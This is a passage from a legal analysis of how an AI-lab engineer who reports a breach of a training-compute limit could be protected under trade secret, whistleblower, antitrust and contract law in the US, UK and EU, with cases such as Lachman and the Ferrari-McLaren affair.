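Her protection is less clear if the evaluator never sends the logs, because nobody would then have disclosed anything to an official, even indirectly. A court might protect her anyway, because she can't control what the evaluator does, but the wording is against her. A rule requiring evaluators to relay reports of suspected violations to officials would remove most of this risk.

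In theory, B could also be the intermediary, since the section doesn't say who can be one. But B could use the logs for its own purposes as soon as it received them, and the engineer would struggle to explain why she hadn't written to the attorney general herself.

The early decisions on the immunity don't resolve these questions. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken documents and a company laptop. According to the law firm Orrick, his lawyer told the company that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries, and that Loftus had taken them to stop anyone destroying them. Loftus asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, claiming immunity. The court refused because, as *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) explains, a defendant has to present evidence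 that the immunity applies. The court also ordered him to return the documents.

Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, argued that the court had "misconstrued" the immunity, according to PacerMonitor. He argued in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Congress wanted to spare whistleblowers the cost and risk of trade secret lawsuits. The immunity reassures an employee much less if she has to litigate for months to prove her purpose. The judge's caution is understandable, though, because it wasn't yet clear whether Loftus had given all the documents to his lawyer or might use them for something else.

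The first employee to win immunity had a much simpler case. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a former manager was suing the drug company Lannett, which responded that she had given its trade secrets to her attorney. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* notes that she disclosed them under a court order. Neither case involved a report that someone else passed to an official.

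### Whether the breach itself is a secret

The engineer could avoid much of this trouble by sending B one sentence, "The run exceeded the limit", without the logs.

Under the federal definition, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The 2016 Act specified that these "others" are people who could obtain economic value from the information, and B is clearly one of them.

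A could argue that even the one sentence qualifies. It would suggest to B that A may soon have a more capable model, and B could speed up its own work in response. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, B would also learn that A's run used more than that. The fact that the information is short and simple doesn't rule out protection. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, cited a case about a secret method of cleaning ships' hulls to show that English courts can protect a simple idea.

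The engineer would answer that the secret is valuable to A mostly because B is still keeping a promise that A has broken. Trade secret law exists to protect useful knowledge that a company has developed, and the fact that A broke its promise isn't that kind of knowledge. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, suggests that courts are likely to excuse disclosures relevant to public health or safety, or to a crime or tort.

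She probably has the better argument about the one sentence, but almost no argument about the logs, which could show B how A trains its models. Adding details to the sentence, such as the size of the overrun or the date of the run, would increase the risk.

But the sentence could still breach her confidentiality agreement, which can cover information that isn't a trade secret. The sentence also gives B no proof. She could let an evaluator or the attorney general examine the logs and tell B only the conclusion, but then B would have to wait for someone else to confirm what she said.

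### Confidentiality terms that don't bind her

Some laws override confidentiality agreements. In California, section 1102.5 bars employers from having rules or policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government or to the appropriate people inside the company. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using rules, policies or contracts to block the disclosures it protects. According to the text on FindLaw, it also bars contracts that stop a covered employee from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, which include reports of lawbreaking to any government agency.

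All these bans, like the ban on waivers in S. 1792, protect only reports to listed recipients. So A's contract can still stop the engineer from reporting to B, to the industry forum, or to an evaluator A hasn't authorised her to speak to.

British law is more flexible. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act makes any agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. Section 43G can protect a disclosure to anyone, including B, so the contract can't bar the engineer's disclosure if she meets that section's conditions. However, she can't be sure in advance that she has met them.

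In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who declined to sign, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

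Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained related terms. OpenAI apologised, promised not to take back vested equity and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual. Some former employees signed the *Right to Warn* letter less than two weeks later.

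In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a separate complaint to the SEC, in which the complainants alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to impede communication with SEC staff about possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

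SB 53 now prohibits terms that stop a covered employee from reporting a violation to the attorney general. It doesn't prohibit a promise not to criticise the company in public or to a competitor, as long as the promise makes an exception for the recipients listed in the law. The difficulty of winning a lawsuit against an employee may also offer her little protection, because a company that can cancel her vested equity may not need to sue.

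### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

Another dispute at OpenAI was about whether a few words in a document were confidential. In April 2024, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI. The Information reported at the time that the reason was an alleged leak.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, and had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal practice at the company and that he had removed anything sensitive first. According to him, when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

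He thought he was fired mainly because of a different document, a memo he had sent to members of OpenAI's board after a security incident, in which he argued that the company's protection against foreign spies was inadequate. He said he received a warning for sending it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised while at the company did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security, and said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

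These accounts don't show which reason mattered most, but the federal immunity would have done little for him either way. The outside researchers were neither officials nor, as far as is known, attorneys, and he was asking for feedback rather than reporting a crime. The immunity also doesn't prevent dismissal. A planning date is about as brief as "The run exceeded the limit", so his experience suggests that the engineer shouldn't assume A will treat such a short statement as harmless because it contains no technical details.

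### The defence of public policy

Judges in England and the United States excused some breaches of confidence long before legislatures wrote whistleblower laws. They considered whether the disclosure served the public interest, and sometimes whether the recipient had a good reason to receive it, rather than checking the recipient against a fixed list.

The English defence goes back to *Gartside v Outram* (1857), in which a former sales clerk said that his employer was defrauding its customers. The judge held that nobody can have a duty to keep quiet about fraud. The Court of Appeal (Denning, Salmon and Winn) extended this principle in *Initial Services Ltd. v. Putterill and Another* (1967). A sales manager at a laundry company had resigned and given a newspaper documents about an alleged agreement between laundries to keep prices up. He claimed that the company had failed to register the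 agreement as the law required. The company sued him, and the court refused to strike out his defence.

Lord Denning held that the public interest defence could cover "crimes, frauds and misdeeds", including those already committed, if disclosure was in the public interest. But he thought the recipient should have "a proper interest to receive the information", as quoted by Koomen in *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence*. That would normally be the police for a crime, while some misdeeds could justify telling the press. He left open what would happen if an employee acted out of spite or sold the information.

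B has a more obvious interest in the engineer's news than a newspaper, because it is limiting its own training in reliance on A. B is also the recipient most able to misuse the information, and an English court could restrain it from using anything it knew to be confidential. The engineer would therefore have a plausible defence for the one-sentence message but a poor one for the logs.

A later case supports disclosure to private verifiers. In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers* (1984), a newspaper had obtained recordings of a jockey's telephone calls that it said revealed misconduct. The Court of Appeal stopped it from publishing them before trial, and the senior judge said the paper could serve the public interest equally well by giving the recordings to the police or the Jockey Club, a private organisation that regulated horse racing. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose job is to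 check A's commitments should have a proper interest in the logs. A forum that investigated breaches might have one too, even though A's competitors help to run it.

English judges have disagreed about how serious the misconduct must be. Koomen describes a 1973 decision that limited the defence to grave misdeeds, and a 1975 decision that negligence wasn't enough. But a judge in 1979 suggested that an employee could reveal an impending chemical disaster even if nobody had done anything wrong. The engineer would have a strong defence if the run was dangerous, but she might struggle if A had gone slightly over the limit by mistake. Koomen also reports the criticism that the defence amounts to "an invitation to judicial idiosyncrasy", and she would find it hard to predict the result before she sent her message.

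The American case closest to hers is the Tenth Circuit's *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972). Charles Lachman and others held the oil and gas rights to a piece of land in Oklahoma. In 1967, they hired Sperry-Sun to survey their well, under a contract that forbade the company to tell anyone else the results. The survey showed that the well had drifted sideways and was taking oil and gas from beneath the neighbouring land. Sperry-Sun's employees told the owners of the oil and gas rights there, who sued and won the proceeds of the well. Lachman's group then sued Sperry-Sun for breaking the confidentiality agreement.

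The federal appeals court ruled for Sperry-Sun. The contract had been proper when the parties signed it, but enforcing it now would help Lachman's group take gas that belonged to someone else. Under Oklahoma law, a driller who took a neighbour's gas was liable for the damage, and doing so knowingly was a crime. Lachman's group said that they had strayed by accident, but the court held that this didn't matter because the injury to the neighbours was the same. The court also worried that someone who suspected a crime would otherwise have to choose between breaking a contract and staying silent.

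The decision is unusually helpful to the engineer because the recipient was a private party with a commercial interest in the information. The court also relied on *Willig v. Gold* (1946), a case from California, where she works. Gold had told an insurance company that his former client was paying too little for its policies, and the insurer shared the money it recovered with him. The California court held that he had no duty to hide the client's dishonesty from "the party prejudicially affected". B would be in the insurer's position if A had broken its promise to B.

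But Lachman's neighbours owned the gas under a statute, whereas B owns nothing that A has taken. If the training limit is a voluntary pledge, A may not have committed any legal wrong against B. If the limit is in a binding contract, A has wronged B, but a court might not think an ordinary breach of contract is serious enough to override a confidentiality agreement. Companies often break contracts, and employees usually can't reveal their employer's confidential business to the other side when this happens.

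The engineer would have a much better case if A had assured B in writing that every run was within the limit. B would then be limiting its training because of a false statement, much as Gold's insurer charged too little because of one. If A knew the statement was false, B might have a claim for fraud. Developers that want insiders to be able to rely on *Lachman* could therefore require each other to send regular signed statements of compliance.

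Even then, the defence would cover only part of what she needs. The Tenth Circuit refused to enforce "all of the silence", which suggests that the rest of the contract could still bind Sperry-Sun. The engineer could use the case to defend telling B that A exceeded the limit, but not sending B the logs. *Lachman* also concerned a claim for breach of contract, decades before Congress created the federal claim for trade secret misappropriation. A could argue that Congress rejected a wider immunity when it wrote a narrow one in 2016. Sperry-Sun was also a contractor defending itself against a former client, so the decision wouldn't stop A from firing an employee.

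### The two European exceptions

The EU has one exception for trade secret claims that doesn't depend on the recipient and another that does.

The first is Article 5(b) of Directive 2016/943, the EU's trade secrets law. It requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided she acted to protect the general public interest. It doesn't restrict who receives the disclosure, so it could cover a message to an evaluator, the forum or B. It also isn't limited to illegal acts. If A publicly promised to limit its training for safety reasons and secretly broke that promise, a court could reasonably call this misconduct.

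The engineer would have to prove her purpose, and her choice of recipient would be part of the evidence. Telling an evaluator would be easy to explain. If she told B, A would say that she wanted to help a competitor, and this would be hard to refute if she had sent technical details or was looking for a job at B. The exception also applies only to the remedies in the trade secrets directive, so it doesn't by itself protect her from dismissal or from a claim that she broke her employment contract.

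The second exception, Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive, is much broader. An employee who reports properly under that directive doesn't violate any restriction on disclosure, including one in her contract, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. If her report contains trade secrets, Article 21 treats the disclosure as lawful under the trade secrets directive. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking.

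However, she gets this protection only if she uses one of the directive's three kinds of report and the breach is within the directive's scope. If the engineer in Dublin sends the logs to the AI Office because A has broken the AI Act, she can have both immunity and job protection. If she privately tells B instead, she can rely only on Article 5(b). She could then defeat A's trade secret claim and still have no protection under either directive if A dismisses her.

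## Reports to a competing developer or a forum of competitors

When the engineer emails A's training logs to B, she does what trade secret law exists to prevent. She gives valuable information, which she got through her job and promised to keep secret, to a company that could profit from it. Only her purpose distinguishes her from an employee who sells secrets, and a court would have to infer it from what she sent, what she asked for and what she did next.

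Taking a job at B would be the most damaging evidence against the engineer. AI developers recruit from one another, and California doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal analysis of recent AI cases, describes trade secret law as one of the few tools such employers have left. It reports that companies filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024. If the engineer reports the oversized run in March and starts work at B in September, A will say that she shared the logs to get the job. She may have left because A mistreated her after she complained, but she would have to persuade a jury of that.

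If she held a grudge against A, for example because it had refused her a promotion, A could also use that to argue that she acted maliciously and should pay additional damages. She would be more believable if she had not asked B for anything and had turned down its recruiters.

### B's own liability

The email could also make B liable for misappropriating a trade secret. Under 18 U.S.C. 1839(5), a company misappropriates a trade secret if it acquires the secret and "knows or has reason to know" that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include bribery, breaking a duty of secrecy and persuading someone else to break one. A company can also be liable for using or disclosing a secret without consent if it knows that the secret came from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.

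B could hardly claim ignorance after receiving A's internal logs from A's own employee. If B copied A's training methods, it would be using a trade secret. If B merely responded to the news by abandoning the limit too, it is less clear whether this would count as use. A could argue that B used confidential information to plan its business. B would have a good answer if it had seen only a one-sentence message about the breach, but if it had the logs, it would be harder to show that it hadn't relied on them.

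The logs can also cause problems for B's own research. Suppose B's staff are already developing a training method like A's, and one of them opens the logs. When B releases its next model, A can claim that the method came from the logs, and B will need records showing that it developed the method independently. B might also have to take a senior researcher off the project because she read the logs.

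B's lawyers would therefore probably tell it to:

- Send the email to the legal department, stop anyone else from opening the attachment, and find out who has already read it.
- Keep a sealed copy, because deleting the email could look like destroying evidence.
- Avoid asking the engineer for more, paying her or discussing a job. If B requested further logs, A could accuse it of inducing her to break her duty.
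- Decide whether to tell A, a government official or the embedded evaluator.

The last decision could be disastrous for the engineer. In 2006, PepsiCo received a letter offering to sell it Coca-Cola's secrets. It passed the letter to Coca-Cola, which contacted the FBI. A federal judge later sentenced Joya Williams, the Coca-Cola secretary who had taken the material, to eight years in prison. Williams wanted money, which makes her conduct very different from the engineer's, but B would have a reason similar to PepsiCo's for telling A, because doing so would help show that B hadn't wanted the logs. No whistleblower statute discussed so far requires B to keep the engineer's name secret.

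B would have a better option if its agreement with A allowed it to request an inspection. B could make the request without passing on the logs or naming the engineer, although A would probably ask what prompted it.

### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

A dispute between two developers suggests that B would be fairly safe if it received the logs and did nothing with them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to obtain its secrets. Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, first dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

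She also refused to hold OpenAI responsible for what the employees had allegedly taken. Schrager reported in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* that they weren't working for OpenAI at the time of the alleged misappropriation, and that xAI had no evidence that they used the secrets after they joined.

xAI tried again with a narrower case. It alleged that one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, had revealed training techniques for its Grok 4 model in a presentation to OpenAI during recruitment. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and didn't allow another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported her view that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

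According to Mondaq, the claim failed because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI knew or should have known that Li was disclosing trade secrets. The judge also held that a company has to do something active to "acquire" a secret, and even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only received them.

The first reason wouldn't help B, because the engineer's email would make the source obvious. The second would, because B didn't ask for the logs. Opening the email shouldn't by itself make B liable for acquiring them, but B would lose this protection if it used the logs or gave them to the other members of a forum. The protection also doesn't cover the engineer, since Mondaq notes that a job candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets risks liability even if the new employer escapes it.

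International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported in July that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so the ruling may not stand. On 30 September, the judge rejected OpenAI's request for about $1 million in legal fees. She found that xAI's claims had fallen short but weren't objectively specious, according to *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026). A developer in A's position could therefore bring a weak case against B without necessarily having to pay B's legal fees, so B has a reason to be cautious even if it expects to win.

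### Ferrari and McLaren

The closest example of an insider reporting a breach to a competitor comes from motor racing. In March 2007, Nigel Stepney, a senior engineer at the Ferrari Formula One team, told McLaren's chief designer, Mike Coughlan, about two features of Ferrari's car that he suspected were illegal. McLaren's head, Ron Dennis, said his team asked the sport's governing body, the FIA, about both, and that the FIA objected to one of them, a device attached to the car's floor. Ferrari had won the season's first race with the device. It kept the win but had to change the car.

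McLaren's managers said they then told Coughlan to end the contact, but he stayed in touch with Stepney. According to the FIA World Motor Sport Council's decision of 13 September 2007, Italian police found that the two men had exchanged at least 288 text messages and 35 telephone calls between March and early July. In April, Stepney gave Coughlan about 780 pages of Ferrari's technical documents. Ferrari found out, obtained a court order and recovered them from Coughlan's home.

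In July, the council held that McLaren had broken the rules by possessing Ferrari's information, but imposed no penalty because it lacked evidence that the team had used the information. Emails between Coughlan and two McLaren drivers then emerged. In one, a test driver asked for the weight distribution of Ferrari's car so he could try it in McLaren's simulator.

The council removed all of McLaren's points in the 2007 constructors' championship and fined the team $100 million, minus the income it would lose with those points. The drivers kept their points because the FIA had promised not to punish them if they supplied evidence. The council had no evidence that McLaren had copied a complete Ferrari design, but it reasoned that what Coughlan knew must have influenced his advice to colleagues, such as which projects to pursue. McLaren apologised that December, after a further FIA investigation,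 and offered to suspend work on three technical systems.

The FIA treated the tip differently from the documents. It acted on the tip and didn't penalise McLaren for passing it on, although Stepney had no permission to share either the tip or the 780 pages. McLaren took the tip to a body that could examine the car and rule on it. B could similarly tell the attorney general or the embedded evaluator what it had heard, and avoid the logs.

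Stepney's tip was useful without documents because the FIA could check a suspicious part by looking at the car, whereas B couldn't confirm the engineer's message by looking at A's finished model.

Ferrari dismissed Stepney, and he later accepted a 20-month sentence from an Italian court as part of a plea agreement. He may have been sincere about the floor device, but he had complained publicly about his position at Ferrari, and in June 2007 he and Coughlan had met another team, Honda, to discuss jobs. A would look for this kind of evidence.

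### When the commitment itself may be illegal

B's lawyers would also worry that the training limit itself might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, and it includes limits on training compute among the forms of coordination that raise antitrust concerns. Courts condemn the plainest restrictions on output without considering their benefits. If the agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, they instead apply the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

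A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. A and B could try to distinguish their limit from the engineers' ban by arguing that it makes AI products more trustworthy or is a necessary part of joint safety research.

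Four subscribers to AI services have already sued over an alleged slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies agreed to it on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders said they agreed. Public support may not prove that the companies made an agreement. An email from A's engineer telling B that A had exceeded their limit would be much better evidence, and plaintiffs suing A and B could demand it from B.

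The email could also count as an exchange of sensitive information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing information about technical threats as relatively safe, and discussing training investment, release dates and the pace of development as riskier. Competitors who know each other's plans can more easily avoid competing. Members of a price-fixing cartel also need to find out when one of them is cheating, and the engineer's email would similarly reveal a breach of A and B's limit.

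A single unauthorised email isn't an agreement between A and B, so it wouldn't violate section 1 by itself. But if each company invited its staff to report breaches to the other, the invitations would form part of the companies' agreement. The legality of the invitations would depend largely on whether the limit was lawful.

Antitrust officials have given developers some reassurance, but not an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns, and Mondaq notes that the department is reportedly considering new guidance. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both regulation and an exemption. It also reports that OpenAI's chief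 lobbyist said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust specialists. Most opposed an exemption but thought that guidance would help. Several suggested that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In their request, A and B could describe both the limit and their plan for reporting breaches. A favourable letter would make a lawsuit by the department unlikely, but it wouldn't stop consumers from suing.

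### Reporting the pact or reporting its breach

Antitrust law protects some employees who report on agreements between competitors. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (CAARA), passed in 2020 (15 U.S.C. 7a-3), forbids employers to punish employees, contractors or agents for reporting a suspected antitrust crime. Its list of who can receive a protected report closely follows the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which includes federal law enforcement agencies but not competitors. An employee who wins a claim can get her job back, with back pay and other compensation.

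The Act could protect the engineer if she tries to end A and B's agreement, but not if she tries to make A keep it. It could protect her if she believes that their limit is an illegal cartel and tells the Justice Department. If she instead believes that the limit keeps people safe and tells B that A has broken it, she isn't protected, because B isn't a listed recipient and A didn't violate antitrust law by exceeding the limit. If anything, A was competing harder by doing so.

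The first employee's protection is limited because the Act's definition of "violation" excludes a civil violation "that is not also a criminal violation". The Sherman Act describes every violation of section 1 as a crime, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that a conviction requires proof of intent. In practice, the Justice Department prosecutes blatant conduct such as price fixing and bid rigging.

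The engineer would only need to reasonably believe that the limit was criminal. That belief would be plausible if A and B had agreed on the limit secretly and used safety as a pretext, but much less plausible if they had announced it publicly and discussed it with the department.

The Act also does not protect anyone who "planned and initiated" the violation. An engineer who only followed the limit would keep her protection, but the executive who proposed it to B might not.

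She couldn't easily use the Act to save the limit. If she told the Justice Department that the limit existed and that A had broken it, only the first part of her report would concern a possible antitrust crime. She would have to reasonably believe that the agreement she wanted A to keep was criminal, and her report would invite the department to challenge it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The engineer might think an industry forum is a safer recipient than B because the forum has its own staff. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director described it to Congress as an industry-supported nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

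The members signed the agreement behind their private information-sharing system in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, takes place between companies and is limited to members. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it.
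- "Capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons or to act autonomously.

A's breach of the training limit doesn't fit any of these categories. If the oversized run produced a model with dangerous abilities, the third category would cover those abilities, but it wouldn't obviously cover A's broken promise not to train the model.

The agreement also restricts what members can do with the information they receive. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. None covers checking whether another member has kept a promise. One mentions compliance procedures, but only in connection with internal policies. So even if A's own representative sent B details of the run through the forum, B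 might break the sharing agreement by using them to accuse A.

The forum's public descriptions don't give an employee a right to use the system on her own initiative. The parties are the companies, and an employee who submits information normally does so for her employer. If the engineer's job included sending A's jailbreak reports to the forum, that wouldn't authorise her to send A's training logs.

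There is a reasonable case for keeping the system this way. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share less when they fear legal liability, penalties or competitive disadvantage. According to its *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the forum was planning to try sharing with developers outside its membership. Members might stop sending such material if others could use it to prove that the sender had broken a commitment.

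A forum could still check commitments under a separate agreement. Its staff could examine the engineer's logs and tell the members only whether A had exceeded the limit, without revealing A's training methods to B. But the members fund the forum, so its staff would need protection from A's influence. Using a forum wouldn't remove the antitrust risk, because courts can treat an association's rules as an agreement between its members. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust law.

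### A legal shield for sharing between companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies, including competitors, share "cyber threat indicators", such as details of an attacker's methods or a security flaw, and measures for defending against them. If companies follow the Act's rules, the sharing is exempt from antitrust law and they are immune from lawsuits over it.

The Act would help if A wanted to warn B about hackers trying to steal model weights. It wouldn't cover A telling B the size of its training run, because that isn't information about a cyber threat. The Act also states that it doesn't permit competitors to exchange information about "future competitive planning", so A and B couldn't rely on it to discuss their next runs.

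The Act defines a private entity to include a company's employees, so the engineer could perhaps claim a right to share threat information herself. But the Act also preserves existing contracts and trade secret rights, so A could still enforce her confidentiality agreement. The Act adds no protection against dismissal.

An AI version could let developers exchange figures showing whether they had kept to a limit on training. That would reduce B's legal risk and might make B more willing to read an insider's report. It would protect the engineer only if Congress also gave employees rights against their own employers.

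The 2015 Act's future is uncertain. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. It has since depended on short extensions, the latest of which runs to 11 December 2026. If it lapses again, it will still protect earlier exchanges but not new ones.

Companies would then have to rely on the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement focuses on technical information, not output or strategic plans. As Mondaq points out, such guidance governs only how the agencies use their own enforcement powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but it can't prevent a private lawsuit.

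## Protection by private agreement

A contract could give the engineer much of the protection that the statutes leave out. Suppose A and B appoint the same private verifier to check that they keep to their training limit, and each company promises the verifier, the other company and its own staff that it won't punish anyone for reporting a breach to the verifier. The engineer could then rely on A's promise, even though no statute lists the verifier as a recipient.

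### What developers promise now

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy gives staff several internal contacts and an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation, and recognises their right to report to government agencies. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policies or the law.

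Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out its safety commitments, was more specific. In it, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy, with protection from retaliation. Reports would go to the executive responsible for the policy, or to board members if they concerned that executive. An employee wouldn't have to show that a breach was illegal, so the subject test would not be an obstacle. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

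Anthropic's terms with METR give staff more freedom to talk to evaluators than OpenAI's terms with Apollo do. It is less clear whether an employee of either company could enforce a promise not to punish her for telling an evaluator about a broken commitment.

A company policy may also be easy to withdraw. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's supreme court held that an employer could end a job security policy that had no fixed duration, as long as it waited a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and didn't interfere with vested benefits. An AI company could similarly drop a whistleblowing policy that wasn't part of a binding contract.

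The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for developers to publish their policies, runs a service called Third Opinion. According to Gitau and colleagues, it lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. The engineer could use it to check whether she had understood the limit correctly, but it wouldn't protect her job.

### The authorised channel

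The contract would have to specify who can report what to the verifier, and it should cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, once had to clarify its ban on punishing people who report to it. The ban originally referred to hospital staff in general, and Relias Media's *Physicians, medical staff may report safety concerns without fear of disciplinary action* reported that the organisation later made clear that it also protects doctors.

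The contract should let the engineer report anything they reasonably believe breaches the commitment, even if it is legal. It should also list the approved ways of contacting the verifier, such as a secure inbox or a meeting at its offices. To avoid disputes like the one over "unsanctioned channels" at OpenAI, it could bar the company from dismissing the engineer for contacting the verifier through an unapproved channel.

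A could also state in the contract that it has authorised the verifier to investigate staff reports on its behalf. In the United States, the engineer would then have a stronger argument that the verifier was "working for the employer" under Sarbanes-Oxley or S. 1792. In Britain, her report would count as a report to A under section 43C(2). The authorisation should cover only staff reports, because a verifier that did all its work on A's behalf would look less independent.

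### The promise not to retaliate

Employers can punish employees in ways other than dismissal, so developers could adapt the broader definition of retaliation in the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*. The definition includes acts that threaten the "economic interests" of people who report, their families or their associates, if the acts lack a good-faith basis or are disproportionate.

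Equity may be the main economic interest for AI staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. They note that American courts haven't settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee hasn't yet earned. A company could settle the matter by contract, for instance by promising that an employee's equity will continue to vest during a dispute. It could also promise not to withdraw visa sponsorship, which many AI company employees need to stay in the country.

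The engineer would still have to prove why A punished her. California law presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected activity, and Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to include a similar rule. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason. In a contract, the 90 days should start when A learns of the report. Otherwise, A could learn of it after the period had ended and fire her without triggering the presumption.

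The verifier needs protection too. A should promise not to ask for the removal of an evaluator who receives or relays a report. The verifier should also have a contract lasting several years, with its fees paid in advance, because it is hard to prove why a company declined to renew a contract.

### Permission to reveal secrets

A's consent would solve most of the engineer's trade secret problem. The waiver should also cover breach of contract and copying logs for a report, which the federal immunity doesn't clearly cover. If the verifier has to keep the logs confidential, A can give this permission without losing trade secret protection.

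A can waive only its own rights. If the logs contain customer data or technical details that a chip supplier gave A in confidence, A would need the customer's or supplier's permission, or the engineer would have to leave that material out.

The waiver doesn't have to let her send anything to B, because the verifier could tell B whether A exceeded the limit.

### The right to enforce the promises

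If A makes its promises only to B and the verifier, the engineer may not be able to enforce them. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit her.

Two decisions show how workers can fail to enforce a contract between companies. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers relied on a code of conduct in the supply contracts, which set labour standards and let Walmart inspect factories. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because Walmart had reserved a right to inspect without promising to do so. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee sued the payroll company her employer used. California's Supreme Court held that she couldn't enforce the payroll contract because its purpose was to help her employer, not the employees.

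A and B could avoid both problems by stating that the promises are meant to benefit employees and that employees can enforce them. But California's Civil Code lets an outsider enforce a contract only until the parties rescind it, so A and B might rescind the agreement before she acts. A should therefore put the same promises in each employee's contract and agree that no later change will affect a report already made. English law is somewhat safer for her because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 generally prevents the parties from removing her rights without her consent once they know she has relied on them.

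### Arbitration

Arbitration could be quicker than a lawsuit, and A might prefer it because the logs would stay out of public court files. The engineer would benefit most if the arbitrator could grant temporary relief, by ordering A to keep paying her or to keep her in her job until the case ended. Gitau and colleagues recommend temporary relief for S. 1792 as well, because a remedy after a long case may come too late.

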